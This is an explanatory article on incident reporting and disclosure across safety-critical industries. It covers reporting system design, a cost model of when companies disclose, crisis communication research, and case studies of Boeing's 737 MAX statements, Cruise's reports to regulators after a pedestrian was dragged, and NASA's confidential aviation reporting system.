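# How organisations disclose and investigate safety incidents

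## What is reported, to whom, and who may see it

Incident reporting means recording events that caused harm, or nearly did, and passing the record to someone who can act on it. Airlines, nuclear plants, railways, hospitals and drug makers all do it, some because the law requires it and others because they expect to learn from it. The organisation where the event happened usually knows first, and for a while may be the only one that knows. It has to decide how hard to look for the causes, whom to tell, and how much to say. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same decisions with newer rules and much less experience.

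### Four words and a patch of oil

Oil that has dripped from a machine onto a factory floor is a hazard, a condition that can cause harm. If a man slips on it but grabs a rail and stays on his feet, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If he can't reach the rail and bruises an elbow when he falls, that is an incident, an unintended event in which a system caused harm or crossed a safety limit. If he breaks his hip, it is an accident, which is an incident with serious harm.

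The example of the slip on oil comes from *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for employers by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. HSE traces the slip to poor maintenance and housekeeping, then to a lack of supervision, and finally to managers with no commitment to safety. Failings of that last kind are root causes because the other failings grow out of them, and they often lie far from the event in time and place. Mopping the floor prevents only this slip, so root-cause analysis looks for the conditions that made it possible, with the aim of preventing similar accidents.

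HSE holds that near misses are as worth investigating as accidents, because often only luck separates the two. Near misses are also much easier to investigate. A worker who opened the wrong valve and hurt nobody will probably admit it and add that the valves all look alike. If a colleague was scalded, the same worker may say he has no idea how it happened. Near misses are also far more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries to find practices AI could borrow. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

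Wei and Heim also distinguish a hazard from a situation, which is a hazard exposed to surroundings in which it could do damage. Oil in a locked storeroom is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when it is in a corridor that people use. In AI, a dangerous capability inside a model is a hazard, and releasing that model to the public creates a situation. People may notice an incident without looking for it, but they find a hazard that has not yet come close to hurting anyone only by looking for it, through tests or audits.

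Documents define "incident" differently, so it helps to check the definition before relying on a document's numbers. HSE uses the word only for near misses and dangerous conditions, not injuries. The Government of Jersey's *Health and Safety* guidance includes both injuries and near misses. Among the AI definitions that Wei and Heim collected, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harm, while the European Union's AI Act limits "serious incident" to a list of actual harms. A company with many near misses could therefore truthfully report no serious incidents under the Act.

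### Three separate questions

Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. In a mandatory system, a law or licence defines what triggers a report, and anyone who then fails to report risks a penalty. Voluntary systems have no formal consequence for not reporting. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting in civil aviation, uses both. According to *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, the mandatory part covers occurrences that endanger an aircraft or people, or would if not corrected, and the voluntary part covers other relevant safety information. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, add citizen reporting, in which the public and watchdog groups submit reports of what they have learned. The AI Incident Database uses citizen reporting, drawing largely on press coverage.

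Reporting systems also differ in whether and how they protect the reporter. A named report, which Wei and Heim call open, identifies the reporter to everyone who reads it. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but does not pass the identity on. If a report is anonymous, even the recipient does not know who sent it, so nobody can contact the reporter with questions. Confidential systems usually de-identify reports before circulating them more widely, removing details that would reveal the reporter or the company involved. Reporters can also be protected from some consequences. A safe harbour is a rule that shields people who report from some penalties, or from having the report used against them. A just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations.

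Information about an incident may go to the public, a regulator, or other companies in the industry. A company may withhold parts of it as commercially sensitive, on the ground that releasing them would help competitors or harm its business. Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting, sharing and disclosure. Reporting goes one way, from one party to an authority. Sharing goes in several directions among parties of equal standing. Disclosure goes from one source to the public or to those affected, so a company can report an incident without disclosing it.

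Much of the confusion comes from the word "confidential", which people use both when the reporter's name is kept secret and when the report itself is. The five systems below, four from Wei and Heim's review and one from European law, combine rules on what is reported, who receives it and who may see it in very different ways.

| System | Must anyone report? | Is the reporter's identity protected? | Who may read the content? |
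|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA | Voluntary | Confidential | The public, after de-identification |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports by licence holders | Mandatory | Named | The public |
| European aviation occurrence reporting | Mandatory, with a voluntary channel beside it | Confidential | Aviation authorities and accident investigators; others on request, within limits; the public sees only aggregates |
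| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for companies | Voluntary | Named | The regulator |
| Information sharing and analysis centres in cybersecurity | Voluntary | Varies between centres | Trusted peers |

Mandatory reporting is hard to combine with anonymity, because an authority that cannot tell who has reported cannot punish anyone for failing to report. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies are in practice open or confidential.

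### From the event to the lesson

Before anyone learns from an event, somebody has to detect it, escalate it inside the organisation and decide to report it. Somebody else then has to receive the report, analyse it, investigate, publish a lesson and check the fix. Information can be lost at each step.

Incidents are most easily missed when nothing visibly went wrong, or when the person who noticed has no way to report it. In an emergency-department study that Wei and Heim cite, staff reports most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also helped to identify them. A system open only to staff would have missed what they knew. With AI incidents, a person may also see the harm clearly but be unable to tell that an AI system caused it, or which one.

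Escalation depends on whether people feel safe. Fear of reprisal is a main reason why individuals keep quiet, and it persists even in anonymous systems. Staff can also become warier of an internal system once they know that the law will require their employer to pass names on. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if reports were protected from legal discovery, the procedure by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents, though a survey cannot show that they would do so. The European aviation rules suggest a remedy, which is to clearly separate the department that handles reports from the rest of the company.

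Whether an organisation reports an incident externally depends on how the rules define what must be reported, and a vague definition leaves room for evasion. When American rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to give the road-safety regulator, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One of them later issued a recall for the same fault. Precise definitions can also leave gaps. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. Firms that fear litigation may also write less down, so that the question of reporting never arises.

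Making a reporting rule as broad as possible does not solve the problem either, because the recipient then gets too many reports of little use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, advises policymakers to decide what a rule is for and design the threshold to match.

In the United States, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead provides a single point of contact, forwarding reports of spills to the environmental agency and reports of train accidents to the rail regulator. Consumers usually report faulty products to the companies that sell them, and rarely to an authority. In a European Commission poll of people who had had trouble with a product, 81% of those who reported it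 told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

Analysts need many comparable reports to find a pattern. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They saw the same problem in the two main public collections of AI incidents, which classify harm differently. European aviation law tries to prevent this with a minimum set of facts for every report, compatible databases and a common risk scale.

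An investigation that stops early misses information. HSE advises basing the depth of an investigation on how bad the outcome could have been and how likely the incident is to recur, regardless of the actual injury. HSE rarely accepts operator error as the sole cause, because poor training, confusing equipment or weak supervision usually make the error likely. Witnesses also stop helping investigators who start by looking for someone to blame.

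The lessons drawn from an incident may be useless, or the public may never see them. HSE's example of a "woolly" recommendation tells operators to take care not to touch the cutters as a machine runs down, but leaves the machine unchanged. Product manufacturers have obtained protective orders and confidential settlements in court that kept defects from the public.

HSE names three final steps that organisations often overlook when fixing a problem: reviewing the risk assessment, telling everyone who needs to know, and monitoring whether the plan is carried out. Overlooking them can have severe consequences. Before the capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987 and the Clapham Junction rail crash in 1988, management had failed to recognise and act on earlier failings. Neglecting these steps also reduces reporting, since, as the European Union's regulation observes, people report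 more when they hear what came of their reports.

### A worker's report and a company's report

A pilot who reports her own mistake and an airline that reports on itself take different risks. The pilot may lose her job or her standing with colleagues. The airline risks fines, lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps revealing useful details to a competitor. De-identification protects the pilot, who is one of thousands, much better than it protects a company in an industry with only a handful of members, where a description of the product may be enough to identify the company. The pilot knows what happened in the cockpit, while the airline has the maintenance records and can see whether other crews had the same trouble.

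European aviation law links the two kinds of report. Staff report to their employer, which analyses the occurrence and sends the authority preliminary results, followed by final results if it finds an actual or potential safety risk. Individuals can also report directly to the authority, which matters when an employer may withhold bad news. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires the frontier developer to report and also creates a hotline for the public, as Wei and Heim (2026) note in the published version of their paper. Reporting an employer's misconduct is a separate activity, whistleblowing, which Wei and Heim leave out of their comparison.

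### Seven dimensions for describing any system

The three questions roughly match three of the seven dimensions that Wei and Heim use to describe a reporting system. They derived the seven dimensions from the literature on nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The right-hand column shows how they apply to European aviation reporting.

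| Dimension | Options | European aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Staff to employer or authority; employer to authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety |
| How far the risk had developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | All four, up to accidents |
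| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Both |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing among authorities, published aggregates, corrective action |

A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found few systems that try to serve both learning and accountability, though one could in principle, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them. American aviation deals with this by sending confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Europe lets reports go to authorities that can order an airline to act, but relies on the law to limit how those authorities use them.

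The comparison cannot show which arrangement works better, because Wei and Heim chose industries whose reporting systems were already robust and well documented, and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their framework is more useful as a checklist. They applied it to 30 articles that discussed reporting systems for AI and found that only three covered all seven dimensions. Eighteen did not address whether reporting would be mandatory, and 21 did not address whether anyone would know who had reported.

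## After an accident: finding causes or protecting reputation

After an accident, a company has to find out what made it possible and keep the confidence of customers, investors and regulators. An engineer looking for causes wants every record and every awkward recollection, and expects to change her mind as evidence comes in. The company's lawyers worry that whatever she writes down will turn up in court. Its communications staff need a short statement within hours and don't want to correct it later. The root causes that HSE traces to management are also the most embarrassing for the people who commission the inquiry.

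Finding causes and protecting reputation sometimes require the same action. A fault that is still in the product may cause a second accident, which would damage the company's reputation far more than a frank account of the first. If outsiders already hold the evidence, the company can only choose whether to describe it first. And if the facts clear the company, it will publish them gladly, so its willingness to release favourable facts is weak evidence of openness.

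### When disclosure pays

Suppose a company counts only its own costs. Disclosing an incident costs it D, which covers the resulting lawsuits, fines, lost sales and management time. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out and E if somebody does. E is usually larger than D because people are angry about the concealment as well as the incident. If the chance of exposure is q, the expected cost of silence is qE, so the company discloses when q is greater than D/E.

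Suppose disclosing an accident costs a company $10 million (D), and being exposed after staying silent costs it $40 million (E). Disclosing is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If the chance is 15%, silence has an expected cost of $6 million, which is $4 million less than disclosing. Three kinds of policy can change that result.

| Change | D | q | E | Expected cost of silence | Does disclosure pay? |
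|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 15% | 40 | 6 | No |
| A safe harbour halves D | 5 | 15% | 40 | 6 | Yes |
| Outside detection doubles q | 10 | 30% | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Penalties for concealment double E | 10 | 15% | 80 | 12 | Yes |

Any one of these changes is enough here, but they are not interchangeable. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, E has to exceed $1 billion before disclosure is cheaper than concealment, and many companies could not pay that much. Penalties for concealment therefore depend on detection. A safe harbour, such as the immunity that American aviation offers to pilots who report, works even when detection is poor. But it can only remove costs that the authority controls, which don't include lost customers, and it may also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

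Penalties for the incident itself discourage disclosure. If the company must also pay a fine of 10 whenever the authority learns of the incident, whether or not the company disclosed it, D rises to 20 and E to 50. The company then does better by disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. A legislator who wants to deter incidents and also encourage disclosure has to make the extra penalty for hiding an incident large compared with the penalty for having one. Penalties for hiding can be large in practice. General Motors agreed in 2015 to forfeit $900 million after admitting that it had not disclosed a deadly defect to consumers and its regulator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

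The main thing the model leaves out is the benefit of disclosure to everyone else, B. Other manufacturers may have the same fault, and customers could protect themselves if they knew. The public is better off with disclosure whenever D < qE + B. If B is 30 in the starting case, the right-hand side is 36 and D is 10. The company still keeps quiet, because it receives none of the 30. The gap is actually wider, because part of D is compensation, which the company loses but the victims gain.

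Three other simplifications matter for the cases below. The model treats the company as one person, although the executive who decides whether to disclose may lose their job over a disclosure that would save the company money. It treats disclosure as all or nothing, when companies often tell one audience more than another. It also assumes that the company already knows what happened, but a company that expects D to be high can choose not to investigate.

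### How organisations handle bad news

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics dealt with an engine warning light but forgot to put back the drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the two accidents looked so different, the airline's managers searched for something that connected them, rather than just disciplining the pilot and retraining the mechanics. They found that the company valued on-time departures so highly that both the pilot and the mechanics had hurried.

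Chris Argyris and Donald Schön supplied the standard terms for this difference in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error without changing its goals and policies, much as a thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold. In double-loop learning, it also reconsiders the goals and policies, as someone might ask whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature. Retraining the mechanics is single-loop learning, while questioning the airline's stress on punctuality is double-loop. Argyris and Schön thought that managers rarely get that far, because they avoid subjects that would embarrass themselves or their colleagues and don't mention that they are doing so. Their evidence, which came largely from their own work with managers, describes a recognisable habit well but does not measure how common it is or how many accidents result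 from it.

Ron Westrum, a sociologist who studied aviation and medicine, sorted organisations by how they treat information in *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004). In a pathological culture, leaders use information for personal power and punish whoever brings bad news. A bureaucratic culture keeps information within departments, and the messenger gets little attention. In a generative culture, people care most about the organisation's task, so they welcome the messenger and investigate failures. Westrum also listed six responses to a warning: silencing the messenger, isolating them, explaining the message away through public relations, fixing only the reported problem, fixing the same problem wherever it occurs, and looking for the root causes.

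The list is easier to use than the three cultures, because an observer can identify a response from records, while identifying a culture partly requires judging people's motives. A large company can also have several cultures at once. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren and colleagues found that software teams with a more generative culture performed better. But survey respondents described both their culture and their performance, so some of the link could come from generally contented people rating both highly.

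### Advice on protecting a reputation

Communication researchers start from the aim of protecting reputation. William Benoit's *Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995) sets out a theory of image repair, which classifies what accused people and companies say in their own defence. They may deny the act or shift the blame. They may plead that they lacked information, that it was an accident or that they meant well. They may try to make the act seem less bad, for instance by stressing their good record or attacking the accuser. They may also promise to correct the problem, or apologise. Benoit built the theory mainly by analysing speeches and statements, a good way to identify which defences were tried but not whether they worked.

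*Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007) summarises Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory. Coombs advises managers to tell people how to protect themselves before considering the organisation's reputation. The more responsibility the public then assigns to the organisation, the more he advises it to concede, from explanation up to apology and compensation. The theory predicts that the public will assign little responsibility for a natural disaster, more for a technical failure, and most for an accident that the organisation could have prevented. It also predicts more blame for an organisation that has had crises before.

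Coombs's theory gives managers a reason to care which cause the public hears about. It holds that a technical failure damages a company's reputation less than a human error by its staff, and that knowing misconduct damages it most. Managers who follow his advice sincerely need to know the true cause, but cynical ones will prefer whichever plausible cause carries the least blame.

An-Sofie Claeys and colleagues tested the theory's central advice in *Restoring reputations in times of crisis* (2010). They gave 316 consumers descriptions of crises, varying the type of crisis and the company's response. Preventable crises hurt reputation most and apologetic responses restored it best, as Coombs would expect. But matching the response to the type of crisis made no significant difference.

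Other experiments concern timing. Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, in *Stealing Thunder* (2005), found that readers judged a company more credible if it broke the news itself, and that readers who found it credible thought the crisis less severe. An earlier study by Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper, *Stormy Weather* (2003), found that journalists trusted the spokesperson more when the company broke the news, but were also more interested in pursuing the story.

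These experiments compare a company that discloses with one that somebody else exposes. In the model's terms, they show that D is smaller than E when q is 100%. They don't cover the case in which nobody ever finds out, which is the one that tempts companies most. The participants also read about companies they had no dealings with and gave their opinions soon afterwards, whereas a regulator's distrust can last for years.

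### Evidence that organisations learn

Haunschild and Sullivan studied the accidents and incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 to find out which kinds of experience made later flying safer. They measured learning as a fall in an airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for other influences. They focused on whether an airline's past accidents and incidents had many different causes or a few similar ones. Investigators listed six causes for a Southwest accident, including birds in an engine, a wrongly rejected take-off and an attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. The only cause they listed for a Delta accident was that an attendant had not sat down during turbulence.

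Airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that this variety makes it harder to just blame the pilot. Once an airline has dismissed or transferred the person at fault, its managers tend to assume the problem is gone. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which are more complex organisations, learned from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology.

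Interviews with executives made Haunschild and Sullivan's explanation plausible, but the statistics do not show what happened inside the investigations. An accident may have six listed causes because it was complicated or because somebody investigated it thoroughly. If thorough investigators list more causes, some of the apparent benefit of variety could come from thorough investigation instead.

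Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from success with learning from failure in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). Using the history of orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004, they estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected its chance of failing on the next launch. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Organisations also learned more from serious failures than from minor ones.

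That last finding suggests that near misses are hard to learn from. When foam from the fuel tank struck a booster on the space shuttle Atlantis in October 2002, the mission succeeded and the shuttles kept flying. Three months later, foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the crew died on re-entry. Foam loss caused the damage on both flights, but only the second led to a full inquiry. Madsen and Desai studied launch failures, which are hard to hide, so their result may not apply to failures that an organisation can conceal.

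In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues studied a programme at the University of Michigan Health System. In 2001 the health system began to investigate medical errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation where it was at fault, and the programme was fully in place by 2003. Using records from 1995 to 2007, Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits became less frequent after the programme began, although hospital lawyers had traditionally feared that such openness would invite more of them.

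| Measure | Before full implementation | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs also fell, by about 59%. D seems to have been much smaller than the lawyers thought. But a before-and-after comparison at one hospital system cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes in those years, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period. The results also cover only liability, so they do not show whether the hospitals made fewer errors.

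A later study in Massachusetts dealt with the first problem by adding comparison hospitals. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) reported that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four participating hospitals, while other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability did not worsen at any of them. This result is weaker than Michigan's but more believable. It supports the claim that hospitals can disclose errors without being ruined, but gives much less support to the claim that they will save money.

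Protecting apologies alone seems to do less than Michigan's approach. Many US states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. D. Benjamin McMichael, R. Lawrence Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who do not perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. An apology can alert a patient to an error. Michigan also investigated errors and offered compensation, but the apology laws require neither.

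### Boeing between two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed its nose down. According to Air Freight News, a single point of failure could trigger MCAS, and the system overwhelmed the pilots.

Within weeks of the accident, an internal Boeing Safety Review Board concluded that unintended activation of MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing, and senior management heard of this on about 15 November, according to shareholder advisory firm ISS's account of the later charges. Boeing was then preparing a press release to accompany the Indonesian government's preliminary report. On 21 November, its communications team suggested removing any discussion of the planned MCAS redesign from the draft.

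Boeing issued the release on 27 November, after its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved it. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), found that Boeing had picked out facts from the Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. Boeing also assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", without mentioning the board's conclusion or the redesign already under way.

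An investigator and a publicist could both have used the facts in the Indonesian report. The SEC objected to Boeing's selection of those facts and to the assurance it based on them. In Benoit's terms, Boeing shifted blame to the airline and its crew while taking corrective action in private. Its engineers were also searching for causes at the time, but the public saw only the company's efforts to protect its reputation.

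Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Regulators grounded the fleet. About six weeks later, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the certification process, although he knew of information that called parts of it into question. Redesigning the software was a single-loop correction. The double-loop question was whether certification had let the fault through, and Muilenburg publicly treated it as settled.

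A franker press release might not have prevented the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already ordered airlines on 7 November to add instructions for pilots to their flight manuals. But knowing about the redesign would have given airlines, pilots' unions and passengers a reason to ask whether the aircraft should fly before the redesign was ready. A company leaves this possible benefit to others, B, out of its own calculation.

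In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, which concerned what they had told investors. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC found negligence, which does not require an intention to deceive, and set up a fund for investors who had lost money. Boeing had separately agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog. That sum included a criminal fine of $243.3 million.

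### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the human driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

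Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told the authorities, and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reconstructed events almost minute by minute.

| Time on 3 October | Inside Cruise | What outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Communications staff do not yet know of the dragging | They draft a line for reporters saying the car stopped immediately after the impact |
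| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts a message about the dragging in a channel with 77 colleagues | Nothing new |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide to leave the public statement alone | Reporters keep receiving the "complete stop" line into the afternoon |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff preparing to meet the federal road-safety regulator have called the movement the "biggest issue" | The regulator hears no mention of it, and the video cuts out |
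| 1:40 p.m. | | The same regulator receives the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | A paralegal who does not know of the dragging files the required crash report | The report leaves the dragging out |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials see the full video and ask about the dragging |

Cruise's first statement to reporters was an honest mistake. It became misleading at about seven in the morning, when leaders who knew it was inaccurate left it unchanged. One participant explained that they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing a statement it had already made. Another employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more unless "backed into a corner". The leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. That correction was true, and it helped the company. Their behaviour fits the third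 of Westrum's six responses.

Cruise's approach with regulators was to play the video and wait for questions. Its staff did not mention the dragging unprompted, even when a bad internet connection interrupted the video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars, had already learned of the dragging from another agency when it received its own copy ten days later. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first report and said in its second, on 10 October, that there were no updates. It included the dragging in its third report, after GM had urged a closer review.

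The disclosure model fits this behaviour badly. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, a contractor had photographed the trail of blood, and Cruise gave the video to several agencies. Exposure was almost certain, so a company weighing that risk would have explained everything on the first morning. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Nobody was responsible for making sure that all the agencies heard the same facts, and some of the staff who briefed officials had not seen the full video.

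The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm had unlimited access to staff and records. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and plainly criticised senior executives. But it was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators, which mattered where accounts conflicted. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video to a CPUC analyst, but she swore that he had not. Quinn Emanuel found support for his account in Cruise's internal messages but did not interview her.

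Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two conclusions are not directly comparable, because Quinn Emanuel was judging all of Cruise's dealings with officials, while the criminal charge concerned the written report, and a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial. Even so, an outsider who relied on the company's own inquiry would have formed a milder view of the reporting than the one Cruise later accepted. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the inquiry, for publishing its findings and for sharing some privileged documents.

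Cruise's official penalties came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that SFist (2024), a local news site, reported it paid the pedestrian. The CPUC had questioned Cruise's offer of $75,000 and suggested $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had not given it the full details. Cruise paid that sum, which was the maximum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. A consent order with NHTSA added $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four earlier crash reports that had also lacked necessary details. The criminal fine was $500,000.

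Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage. The company stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles, cut 24% of its staff and replaced much of its senior leadership. Some of that might have followed from the accident alone, since the software was unsafe in this situation. But E depended mainly on a regulator's power to stop the business, and hardly at all on the daily fine.

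### Signs that outsiders can check

People outside a company can check how it set up the inquiry and what it did with the results, but they can seldom see its motives. Even a company that sincerely wants to find causes will usually want to protect its reputation too. Nobody has tested the signs in the table below as predictors of later safety. A company could fake some of them, though the later ones are hard to fake.

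| What to check | Points to an inquiry into causes | Points to reputation management |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers design, training, staffing and earlier warnings | Covers only the last error, or only someone else's part in it |
| Control of publication | An outsider decides, or the company commits in advance to publish and explains what it removes | The company decides after reading the findings |
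| Corrections | The company corrects its earlier statements as soon as it learns they are wrong | It leaves them standing until someone else publishes the truth |
| Management decisions | Findings state who knew what, when, and what they decided | Findings end with an operator, a supplier or "miscommunication" |
| Fixes | Someone has a deadline, and an outsider later checks the result | The company announces the fix and never mentions it again |

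Boeing's November 2018 release fails on the first sign because it focused on the pilots and the maintenance and left out a design problem that Boeing was already fixing. Cruise fails badly on corrections because its staff did not remove the "complete stop" line from their material for reporters until 13 October, a week after Forbes published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman.

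The inquiry that Cruise later commissioned from Quinn Emanuel has a mixed record. It examined management decisions closely, and Cruise published the findings even though they were humiliating. But the inquiry covered only disclosure. An engineering firm, Exponent, examined the safety of the cars, and Cruise published its analysis of the technical causes with confidential business information removed. SFist reported that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation. Quinn Emanuel recommended changes but had no continuing role in checking them. The criminal settlement provided that check by requiring Cruise to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year to federal prosecutors, who could revive the charge within three years if Cruise failed to do so.

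## Confidential reporting by individuals: aviation and its imitators

Boeing and Cruise decided as companies what to tell outsiders. But the first person to notice a fault is usually a pilot, mechanic or nurse, who has separate reasons to keep quiet. The best-known system for persuading them to report is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for anyone who works in or uses American airspace. It was created in response to an accident that a shared report might have prevented.

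### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. They descended too early to 1,800 feet and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

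The FAA, which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975 and at first received the reports itself. This did not work well. *The Development of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Reynard et al., 1986) describes how reluctant people were to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. By August 1975 the FAA had agreed to hand the work to NASA, which had no such power. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still funds it and offers the incentives for reporting, while NASA reads the reports.

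### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude a controller assigned her, and nobody is hurt. She reports it on a NASA form, online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, holds her name and contact details. According to *NASA's ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event, and one of them may phone her to clarify details. NASA then removes anything that could identify her or others involved, returns the strip with a time stamp as her receipt, and destroys the original report.

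The report is confidential at first, while an analyst may need to ask its author questions. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the report eventually becomes anonymous even to NASA. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

Reports about accidents and crimes are an exception. NASA forwards them to the responsible authorities without removing the names, and tells people not to send them to ASRS.

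### The immunity rule

The pilot gets two protections, which the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not ask NASA for her report or use it against her. And if the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, perhaps from radar, it will not fine her or suspend her certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacks the competence to fly;
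- the FAA has not found her to have committed another violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The time-stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, and that finding stays on her record even though the penalty is waived. The waiver requires five years without such a finding, so a pilot who has used it will usually have to wait five years before she can use it again.

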